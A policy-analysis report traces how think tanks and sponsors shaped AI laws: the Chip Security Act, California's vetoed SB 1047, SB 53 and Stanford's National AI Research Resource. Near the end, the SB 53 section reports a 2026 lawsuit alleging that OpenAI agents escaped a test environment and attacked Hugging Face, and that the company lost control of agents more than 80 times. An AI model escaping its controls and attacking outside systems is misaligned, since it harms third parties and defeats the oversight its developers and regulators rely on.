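Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed, gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico describing this as his first sign of support. Two days later, both chambers still had to pass the final text and the president had to sign it before the measures became law. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, had got another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Huang at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists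 to defeat it. By December 2026 Nvidia was saying it trusted Congress to set limits on chip exports.

### Scoring an unfinished bill

The think tanks' influence on the Chip Security Act is better judged by how much their work changed the bill's chances and contents than by whether it became law. A count of enacted laws would show no success for them on 5 December 2026, but would show one if the president signed the bill later that month, even though their contribution would be the same.

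The research probably had little effect on the bill's chances. Smuggling prosecutions, DeepSeek and the scandal around Huang gave Congress stronger reasons to act than any report from 2024, and Foster was ready to propose tracking on his own. The research probably had more effect on the bill's contents. It gave lawmakers a specific method and reason to think existing chips could support it, and the bill's study of further mechanisms resembles the research agenda that RAND and CNAS had set out.

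Nvidia's change of behaviour deserves a separate score, because it has already happened and would remain even if Congress dropped the bill. The threat of legislation may explain why the company developed location features in 2025, but the timing of the 2026 requirement points more to the Megaspeed investigation. A think tank that helped keep the bill alive could claim a small share of the credit for both, since prosecutors, journalists and members of Congress were also pushing Nvidia in the same direction.

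If the bill passes, Commerce's choice of mechanism will be a better test of the research's influence. A requirement for signed, timed replies would be much harder to explain without the research than a rule that relied on audits, since anyone could have thought of sending inspectors to count chips.

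## California's vetoed AI safety bill, SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required companies to take precautions before training and releasing the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Three outside groups worked on the bill as its official sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. People still disagree about how much of it the sponsors wrote, and the bill's failure raises the question of whether they influenced anything.

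### What the bill would have required

The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and passed a compute threshold. It also covered versions of these models that another developer had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning. No model then in existence qualified. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, lists the main duties of a developer:

- write a safety plan, publish it with sensitive parts removed, and review it every year
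- guard the model against theft and misuse
- keep the ability to shut down every copy under its control
- assess before using or releasing the model whether it could cause a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent one
- hire an outside auditor every year

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for legislators, lists the harms that the bill treated as critical. These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed on its own; and other harms of similar gravity.

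The bill would have protected employees who reported violations. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to check any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, much as Egan and Heim had proposed for cloud providers. It would also have required the state to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, start-ups and community groups.

The attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. Drafts from March and June capped the fine at 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and at 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a $100 million model, those caps are $10 million and $30 million. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) objected that the fines could reach "many millions".

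Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, stressed in an August 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that developers would not have to pay for every disaster involving their models. A developer that took "reasonable care", the standard in ordinary negligence law, would not be liable. He discussed a hypothetical case involving Meta, which lets anyone download its models. Meta's tests show that a future model can easily find ways to attack critical infrastructure, so Meta trains it to refuse, but someone removes that safeguard for very little money and causes a catastrophe. Calvin thought Meta should bear some responsibility for misuse it could foresee. Opponents feared that companies facing such liability would stop releasing open models.

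### How the Center for AI Safety became involved

Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, after finishing a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. It organised the May 2023 statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. By 2024 it had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy.

Wiener became interested in AI risk at least partly through other people. He attended "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, according to a New York Times report cited in the blog Astral Codex Ten, which gave the supporters' side of the story. The blog's author adds that a former girlfriend of his own had explained the subject to Wiener in person. In September 2023 Wiener published an outline bill, SB 294, which stated his aims and left the details for later. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Wiener then looked for organisations to help turn the outline into full legislation.

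In Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast from spring 2024, Calvin said the center created the Action Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking it for help. As a charity, the center could do only limited lobbying itself. Accounts differ on whether Wiener asked for a co-sponsor before or after the fund existed. Either way, he was interested before the fund existed to lobby him, though people with the same worries about AI as the fund had clearly reached him by then.

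In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, traced the connection further back. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups campaigning for more housing, a cause Wiener has long championed. About $500,000 of this went to California YIMBY, which sponsored one of Wiener's housing laws. These grants make it likely that Wiener already knew and trusted people in the same network, but they are poor evidence that those people gave him his views on AI.

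### Did Dan Hendrycks write it?

Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, credits Hendrycks with "a big role in drafting" the bill. Ball went further, writing that Hendrycks and the center had drafted it "in all but name", and Pirate Wires made the same claim about the Action Fund. None of the three sources cites a draft or an email.

Calvin described a smaller role for the sponsors. He said they put "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's outline and suggested amendments, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. Calvin had reason to play down the sponsors' role, since critics were using it against the bill. But even by his account, the sponsors could have written most of the technical language.

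Wiener said that the bill drew heavily on President Biden's executive order, which came out between his outline and the full bill. The compute threshold and the definition of a computing cluster came from the order. According to Calvin, so did the three main dangers the bill addressed: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Whoever drafted these passages was therefore largely adapting the work of Biden's staff.

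But Biden's order required only reports, so the duties to write safety plans and prevent harm must have come from elsewhere. Calvin described the bill as turning the AI companies' voluntary promises into law. According to Astral Codex Ten, CalCompute was the idea of Economic Security California Action, a progressive group concerned with the market power of large companies. In a letter quoted by California's Senate Judiciary Committee, the group also defended rules against price discrimination by cloud providers. These provisions have little to do with catastrophic risk, and Hendrycks seems unlikely to be their author.

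The sponsors probably wrote much of the first detailed version, and the Action Fund probably contributed most of the safety provisions. The evidence that Hendrycks personally drafted the bill is weaker. He defended it in detail online and testified for it in July, but most of the people named as having worked on the text are others. They include Calvin and two guests on Precision-Guided Podcast's *Legislating Artificial Intelligence*: Thomas Woodside of the Action Fund, a former junior fellow at CSET, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group. Wiener openly acknowledged outside help when he defended the bill's scientific basis after the veto, saying that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it.

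### Who changed the text

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Even if the sponsors had written the entire original, they would not have written all of the version that Newsom vetoed.

The March text asked a developer to decide before training whether it could rule out dangerous abilities in the finished model. A developer that could do so would certify this under penalty of perjury and be exempt from most of the bill's other duties. The Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22" because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Senate committee replied that a developer unable to rule out the danger could still train the model if it took precautions. In June, the Assembly committee quoted the Chamber's objection and removed the exemption. This made the bill stricter, because every covered model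 then needed a safety plan and a risk assessment.

| Change | When | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Only models that cost over $100 million | By June | Critics worried about start-ups |
| Shutdown duty limited to copies the developer controls | June | Open-source developers and the Chamber of Commerce |
| Compulsory outside audits | June | The Future of Life Institute and the Assembly committee |
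| CalCompute placed in the University of California | After June | The Assembly committee |
| No new state regulator, the "Frontier Model Division" | August | Anthropic, and legislators trying to save money |
| Fewer penalties before any harm occurs | August | Anthropic |
| No criminal penalty for lying to the state | August | Critics in the AI industry |
| "Reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" | August | Critics in the AI industry |

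The Assembly committee strengthened the bill more than its critics tend to acknowledge. The June draft exempted "derivative" models, and a copy counted as one, so a developer could have escaped most of the duties by copying a model onto different hardware. The committee found and closed that loophole. It also replaced a duty to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a clear prohibition.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a pause in AI development in 2023, recommended compulsory audits in a letter of support before the Senate committee's April hearing. It also asked legislators to remove the $500 million damage threshold, but they kept it.

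Anthropic had more influence on the August version than any other company. It had taken a neutral position and offered its support if Wiener made certain changes. Calvin said Wiener made "a good fraction" of them. Calvin added that California had a huge budget deficit, so the appropriations committee might have cut the new regulator even without Anthropic's influence. Brice (2024) reports in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* that Anthropic had objected to letting the attorney general sue for negligence before any disaster. The final bill narrowed this power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain.

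### Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan

Hendrycks also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing and securing AI models. It launched publicly in July 2024, while the bill was moving through the Assembly. That week, Pirate Wires reported that he could profit from a market the bill would create.

Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits would check whether a company had followed its own safety plan, much as an accounting firm might, and that Gray Swan had no plans to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that an auditor would still need test results, which a tool like Gray Swan's could supply. This was a fair point, because the bill required testing as well as audits, and companies that sell testing tools benefit when the law requires testing.

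On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company took no position on the bill and said it would not become a compliance auditor. Astral Codex Ten valued the stake at about $20 million. His other advisory jobs paid little. Goldman reports that Elon Musk's xAI, which he had advised since 2023, paid him $1 a year, and that Scale AI, which he had joined by November 2024, paid $12, with no shares in either.

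Hendrycks should have sold his stake in Gray Swan, or at least made it public, before his organisation sponsored the bill. But there is little sign that the stake shaped the bill's text. The accusation centred on compulsory audits, which a different organisation had publicly requested and a committee amendment added to the bill. Hendrycks had also been warning about AI risk for years before Gray Swan launched.

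### The campaign against the bill

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was the bill's loudest opponent. Google, Meta, OpenAI, the start-up investor Y Combinator and several trade associations also opposed it. Some opponents circulated claims that the bill would send start-up founders to prison. Calvin pointed out that start-ups training cheaper models were exempt and that perjury requires an intentional lie, but Wiener removed the perjury provision anyway.

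OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate AI and that companies would leave California. Leaving would not have helped them much, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. OpenAI's position was also awkward because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate in May 2023 that it was "vital" for leading AI companies to meet safety requirements, including testing before release.

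Ball made a better case against the bill in the spring. He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that no government department regulates every use of electricity. He also argued that professions such as law and medicine that wanted to keep AI out would use a central AI regulator to do so, and he doubted that foreign attackers would care about California law. The objection to a regulator weakened somewhat when Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, though a smaller state board remained.

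In August eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, thought the science of AI safety was not yet ready for the bill's requirements. Members of Congress rarely intervene against a state bill, particularly one from their own party.

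Pelosi and her colleagues relied partly on Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had written that the shutdown requirement would discourage developers from building on open models, because the original developer might switch them off. But in June the Assembly committee had limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control. Other academic critics included Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun of Meta, and researchers at the University of California and Caltech. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill. Astral Codex Ten noted that Li had founded an AI company backed by Andreessen Horowitz, an interest that was relevant if Hendrycks' stake in Gray Swan was.

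### What the polls asked

Both sides commissioned polls, and the results depended heavily on the wording. The figures for the first four polls below come from Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

| Who paid for or ran the poll | How the question described the bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if a company "did not take appropriate precautions" | About 70% of Californians in favour in late August |
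| Center for AI Safety | Tests for risks such as "shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons" | 77% of Californians in favour |
| Economic Security Project | Almost the same wording | 78% of US voters in favour |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Fines on "small startup companies" that disobey "state bureaucrats" | 28% in favour, 46% against |
| Supporters and opponents together | Wording agreed by both sides | 62% of Californians in favour, 25% against |

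The Chamber's question was misleading, since few small start-ups spend $100 million training a model. The sponsors' questions were more accurate, though they mentioned frightening dangers but not the bill's costs. The jointly worded poll, reported by Astral Codex Ten, is the best guide to what Californians thought. It shows the bill was popular, but less popular than its sponsors' polls suggested.

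### Why Newsom vetoed it

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom waited until almost the last possible day to veto it. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that covering only the largest models might give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large model performing a basic task would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions. He announced that a group of experts, including Li, would work on a different approach.

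The Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill neglected small models, and Sara Hooker made the same argument against compute thresholds in general. Months after the Chamber did so, Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really opposed the bill for this reason. The Chamber certainly didn't want stricter rules for small models, and Newsom did not propose any. The objection about how models are used is also weak for the dangers that worried the sponsors, because a terrorist who uses a model to design a virus will not comply with rules on its use. Any effective precaution has to come earlier, from the developer.

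Supporters of the bill suspected that donors had influenced Newsom more than arguments had. The investor Ron Conway, a close ally of Newsom, had given $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall election, and reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. This gives Newsom a possible motive, but the account comes from anonymous supporters who had just lost. Opposition from Pelosi and other prominent Democrats would have given him political cover in any case. Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom's office had not raised these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

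Overriding the veto required a two-thirds vote in each house. In the Assembly, that meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received. The deadline passed in November without an override.

### Whether the sponsors had any influence

Wiener would probably have introduced an AI safety bill without the Action Fund. He had published his outline before the sponsors began filling in the details, and he could soon borrow definitions from Biden's order. The sponsors contributed mainly by helping him turn the outline into a detailed bill within five months, and then by campaigning for it.

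Wiener claimed after the veto that the debate had "dramatically advanced" AI safety internationally. The debate did attract attention, and at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in support of the bill, as did more than 120 Hollywood figures. But the attention also helped opponents. Calvin thought many of them cared less about this modest bill than about stopping other states from copying it, so the sponsors may have mobilised people who would fight the next bill too.

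Wiener also said that the bill had forced AI companies "to get specific" about safety rules, but it revealed what they would accept more than it changed their minds. Anthropic did get specific, telling Newsom that some framework for advanced AI was critical whether or not he signed the bill, but it moved from neutrality to cautious support only after Wiener had changed the text to meet its requests. Google, Meta and OpenAI remained opposed.

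The sponsors have a stronger claim to have influenced SB 53, the AI law that Wiener introduced next and Newsom signed in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces the law's history from SB 1047 through the veto and Newsom's expert group. The same committee's earlier *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (Bennett, 2025) shows that in early July 2025 the bill was still about CalCompute and whistleblowers, both taken from SB 1047. Wiener added safety disclosures only after the expert group had reported, so those provisions may have come from the group rather than the sponsors. CalCompute can be traced more clearly to Economic Security California Action, the sponsor that critics of Hendrycks hardly mentioned.

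## The California expert report and SB 53

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, another AI safety bill from Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom, Wiener and the bill's sponsors all credited a report by the experts Newsom had turned to when he vetoed the earlier bill. But many of the law's ideas were older than the report, and legislators left out one of its main recommendations, independent checks on what companies disclose. The report probably influenced Newsom's decision to sign the bill more than it influenced the bill's contents.

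### The governor's working group

Newsom asked three people for the report: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), Li had lobbied against SB 1047, so critics could not easily accuse Newsom of leaving the question to supporters of the vetoed bill.

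The three led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers of its report, and the writing group included Deborah Raji, who had criticised the focus on human extinction. The reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047; Markus Anderljung, first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*; and Helen Toner of CSET. All the contributors took part as individuals, so the report does not represent the views of Carnegie or the universities.

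The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 with an online form for comments, and received more than 60. Universities, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. The group summarised the comments without naming the senders, so it is hard to trace any change to a particular organisation. The final version came out on 17 June with more evidence of danger from recent models, a discussion of whether compulsory disclosure might violate free speech, and sharper criticism of rules that rely on training compute alone.

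### "Trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report that Bengio led. A government that acts early may impose rules that turn out to be useless, and one that waits for proof may act too late. The report favours rules that produce evidence, so that later decisions can be better informed.

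Disclosure by the companies comes first, because they know the most about their models. The group wanted more openness about training data, safety practices, security, testing before release, and how people use the models afterwards. In a 2024 index, 14 large developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for their models' effects.

But a company can disclose only what it knows, and it has an interest in looking safe, so the group wanted outsiders to check. Thousands of researchers would be willing to test models, but companies' terms of service often prohibit this, and those who do it risk losing their accounts or being sued. The group suggested a "safe harbor" that would legally protect researchers who test in the public interest.

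Employees are another source of information, but many existing laws protect only those who report something illegal. The group pointed out that releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy may not be illegal, and suggested that legislators consider protecting employees who report a wider range of conduct.

The group also proposed a system for reporting harms that occur after a model's release, like those for aircraft accidents and vaccine side effects. Developers would have to report harms, and users could do so voluntarily. The group advised starting with a narrow list of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields had overwhelmed officials with reports of little value.

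Much of the supporting evidence is historical. Tobacco companies suppressed research on smoking, and oil companies withheld much of what they knew about climate change. The group cites seat belts and building codes as examples of safety rules that left an industry healthy. Some commenters objected that AI companies already publish far more about risks than tobacco companies did. That is a fair objection to the comparison, but someone still needs to check what the companies publish.

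The group also argued that governments need not wait for a disaster before acting, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. It relied heavily on the companies' own test reports for evidence about AI. OpenAI, for instance, had said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. These admissions are more believable than reassurances because they are bad publicity, but they come from the same companies whose claims the group wanted outsiders to verify.

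Some of the report's ideas predated it. Several of its authors had already helped write a recommendation on incident reporting for the National AI Advisory Committee, a federal body. Newsom's request gave them a chance to offer it to California as well.

The group declined to argue for or against any bill. It did not recommend a specific compute threshold or work out how to enforce whistleblower protections, and it left AI's effects on jobs and the environmental cost of data centres for others to study. It gave mostly warnings about thresholds. Like Heim and Koessler, the group thought compute should serve at most as a first filter. It added that general measures of company size could miss a small developer with a powerful model, such as China's DeepSeek.

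### From one sentence to a law

On 7 January 2025, ten weeks before the draft report, Wiener introduced a one-sentence bill declaring an intention to pass safeguards for frontier models, which might include the findings of the governor's working group. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) shows that on 27 February he replaced that sentence with whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Both provisions came from SB 1047.

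The state Senate approved this narrower bill in May (Miller, 2025, *California Senate advances bill protecting AI whistleblowers*). In early July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added the disclosure and incident-reporting duties that make up most of the law. The table compares the report with the bill before and after the report. The middle column uses the February text because the January sentence contained no rules.

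| Subject | Expert report, June 2025 | SB 53 before the report | SB 53 as signed | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Companies should disclose safety and security practices | Nothing | Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it | Added after the report, but SB 1047 and company practice came first |
| Reports on new models | Companies should disclose testing before release | Nothing | Required at or before release | Added after the report |
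| Outside checks | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | Nothing | Developers describe how they use outside evaluators | Mostly missing from the law |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Nothing | Developers have 15 days; the public may also report | Added after the report; New York's legislature had just passed a similar duty |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Oversight of internal testing as well as released models | Nothing | Regular confidential summaries to the state's emergency office | Added after the report |
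| Whistleblowers | Consider contractors, and dangers that break no law | Protection for employees, some contractors and unpaid advisers | Protection for "covered employees" | Older than the report |
| Training data and effects after release | Companies should disclose both | Nothing | Nothing | Missing from the law; a separate 2024 law covers data |
| Who is covered | No reliance on compute alone or on general company size | Developers of models costing $100 million to train | A compute threshold, and a revenue test for the main duties | Partly against the report's advice |
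| CalCompute | Not among its proposals | A plan for a public cluster | The same plan, if the state funds it | Older than the report; a sponsor's idea |

The whistleblower rules address one of the group's worries. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, and it protects covered employees who report violations of the law. An employee who reveals that the company ignored its safety policy may therefore be reporting something illegal, which might not have been true before.

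### What the drafters copied and what they cut

In process-tracing terms, the signed version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is smoking-gun evidence that its drafters used the report. One of the findings that open the bill credits the working group with "sound principles". Several others repeat the report's main principles almost word for word, and a sentence about aligning companies' incentives is identical in both texts.

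When the legislature copied the group's conclusions, it removed the parts that the law would not carry out. The group had named "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key instruments for transparency. The legislature kept that sentence but cut the third-party evaluations. It also copied a principle about accountability and public trust, without the group's closing words about "a trust-but-verify approach".

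SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework its approach to using outside evaluators, and to state in its report on each new model how far they were involved. But a developer could apparently comply by reporting that it had not involved any. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required an outside audit every year, so on this point it was closer to the expert report than SB 53 is.

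Findings at the top of a law impose no duties, and drafters can add them late in the process to please a governor, so the copied sentences are weak evidence of who thought of the rules that follow. MultiState was surprised by how closely the draft report resembled the final version of SB 1047, and Wiener welcomed it as building on a debate that had begun in the legislature. If the report drew on the debate over SB 1047, some of what SB 53 took from the report originated with Wiener.

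New York's legislators did not need a report from California's governor to come up with similar requirements. They passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before Wiener added safety plans and incident reports to SB 53. The New York bill would have given developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

### The sponsors and the companies

SB 53 had three sponsors: Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newcomer, the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another SB 1047 sponsor, had attracted most of the criticism in 2024 and did not sponsor SB 53.

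When Wiener announced the July amendments, Encode AI (2025), a sponsor of the bill, said they would "codify" the working group's recommendations. This was a sensible way to present the bill, since its predecessor had failed partly because people associated it with activists. It was also unusual, because sponsors generally want some of the credit.

Companies influenced the bill in at least one place. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Encode's Sunny Gandhi said that companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm protected insiders might do by revealing company secrets, and that the sponsors took these concerns seriously. The signed law protects an employee who warns of a catastrophic risk only if the danger is "specific and substantial", words that the February text did not contain. The added wording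 fits Gandhi's account but doesn't prove that a company asked for it.

The law's central duty, publishing a safety framework, was also modeled on the companies' own practice. According to the bill's findings, the major developers were already publishing these frameworks voluntarily. The legislature made the practice compulsory because some developers' reporting was inconsistent or incomplete.

For a few days, the bill also required operators of large computing clusters to collect information about their customers. This requirement was still in the bill on 2 September, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), but was gone by 5 September. SB 1047 had contained a similar duty, but the working group had not asked for one.

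### Did the report make the law possible?

The legislature already supported AI regulation. It had passed the much stricter SB 1047 in 2024, which Governor Newsom vetoed, and it passed the final SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The report therefore mattered chiefly if it changed what Newsom was willing to sign.

The public statements are weaker evidence of the report's influence than they appear. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as building on the experts' recommendations. But Newsom had to explain why he was signing a bill from Senator Wiener, whose last one he had vetoed, and the experts' advice was a good explanation whether or not it was the real reason. Wiener thanked Newsom for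 convening the group, but he had every reason to be gracious to the governor whose signature the bill needed. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes were the most restrained, writing that the law "moves us towards" their principles, which is a fair description of a law that left out most of the verification.

Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. It too mentioned the working group, but it also preferred disclosure to the earlier bill's detailed requirements, so its endorsement may have had more to do with the bill being milder than with the experts' advice.

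The obvious rival explanation is that Newsom would have signed a narrower bill anyway, and that the experts gave him political cover for a broader one by letting him share any blame with them. California would very probably have had a law called SB 53 without the report. The whistleblower and CalCompute version had passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025) records, and Newsom's objections to SB 1047 had been about other things.

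The main question is whether the report led to the bill's disclosure duties. Wiener's behaviour suggests that he thought the report mattered. He kept disclosure out of the February text, disappointing some of his supporters, and added it only after the experts had finished. He would have had little reason to wait if he had expected Newsom to sign a disclosure bill regardless. MultiState thought the report had "perhaps" given Wiener the green light.

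Just before the July amendments, the US Senate voted to drop a plan that would have blocked most state AI laws. Wiener may have been waiting for that vote too.

He had also dropped liability, the part of SB 1047 that companies feared most, and ended one message announcing the amendments with the words "No liability". A developer could face a fine for breaking the new rules, but SB 53 would not make it liable for harm its models caused. Newsom's staff then helped to refine the text. The governor had already said that California should not wait for a catastrophe, so he might have accepted such a bill on its merits.

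The report had influence even if it served as political cover. Newsom announced the group to protect himself from the charge that his veto had left the state with nothing. If the experts had advised waiting for better evidence, he could have cited them to justify vetoing SB 53 as well, and Wiener would have struggled to overcome that. This was a real possibility, because one of the group's three leaders had campaigned against the previous bill. The group exerted influence by recommending action instead of delay, and Li's name made that recommendation more useful to Newsom than the same words from the bill's sponsors would have been.

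The report probably raised the chance that Newsom would sign a disclosure law in 2025, and may have brought the law forward by about a year. California would probably have passed one eventually without the report. Carnegie's influence was smaller than the report's as a whole, since its president was one of three leaders and most of the other authors came from Stanford and Berkeley.

### The law in 2026

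SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The biggest developers already published safety frameworks, so the law's main effect on them was to make those promises binding. They must now follow their frameworks, review them every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. They may not make false or misleading statements about how they are following them. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to BillTrack50. These duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's sales.

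The incident reports are harder for outsiders to judge because the law exempts them from public records requests. Developers send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, but it also keeps the outside researchers whom the working group wanted to involve from using the reports to check anything.

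California's suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, appears to rest on laws older than SB 53. It concerns an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws, so SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly.

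SB 53 may not cover Bonta's allegations that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies, although they sound like violations of it. The law's rules on safety statements and frameworks concern catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Public nuisance law doesn't require harm on that scale.

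The attack may not even have been an incident that OpenAI had to report. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

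No deaths or injuries are known from the Hugging Face attack, so only the clause on deception seems likely to apply, and OpenAI's lawyers could dispute each of its conditions. The working group had recommended starting with a narrow definition and reviewing it regularly. The legislature adopted a narrow definition, and from 2027 the state's Department of Technology is to review the definitions every year.

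According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had engaged constructively with his office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If Bonta's account is right, ten months of compulsory disclosure had not given the state the information it wanted about the most serious failures.

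## Stanford's campaign for a National AI Research Resource

University researchers did much of the early work on AI, but few universities can afford the computing power that companies now use. Since 2019 Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has urged the US government to provide shared computers and data for academics. Congress ordered a plan, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot under President Biden. Under President Trump, the NSF is turning the pilot into a lasting programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Few think tanks can claim credit for a policy idea as convincingly as HAI can for this one. But for 2026 Congress provided only about 7 percent of the money that the official plan had sought in an average year.

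### What researchers would get

In *National AI Research Resource* (2020), Stanford HAI's co-directors, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, proposed giving academics affordable time on powerful computers, secure access to large government datasets, and expert help using both. They called their scheme the National Research Cloud. Li, a computer scientist, later co-led California's expert report, and Etchemendy was a former Stanford provost.

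They illustrated the cost with Meena, a Google chatbot that took nearly $1.5 million in computing to train. That was already too much for most academic projects, and the largest models soon cost far more.

Access to data mattered as much as access to computers. Li and Etchemendy suggested that researchers could use Medicare and veterans' health records, with privacy protections, to improve care and reduce its cost, and use government weather data to forecast crop yields. Etchemendy argued in Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020) that someone at a college in a state like Kansas had "no way" to do such work.

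### From a Stanford essay to a federal task force

Li and Etchemendy first called for the cloud on 22 October 2019, in one sentence of Stanford HAI's *We Need a National Vision for AI* (2019), which proposed spending at least $120 billion over ten years on research, education and support for new businesses. The same year HAI organised a joint letter to the president and Congress from the presidents and provosts of 22 leading universities. It held the letter back when the pandemic began, because university leaders had to concentrate on their campuses. On 28 March 2020 Li and Etchemendy published their own call for a task force from government, universities and industry to set up the cloud.

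By 30 June 2020, Amazon Web Services, Google and Mozilla were backing a bill in Congress to create such a task force, according to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020). Eric Schmidt, who chaired the national commission on AI and security, also supported it. Congress included the proposal in the annual defence bill, which it passed on 1 January 2021, nine months after the call for a task force.

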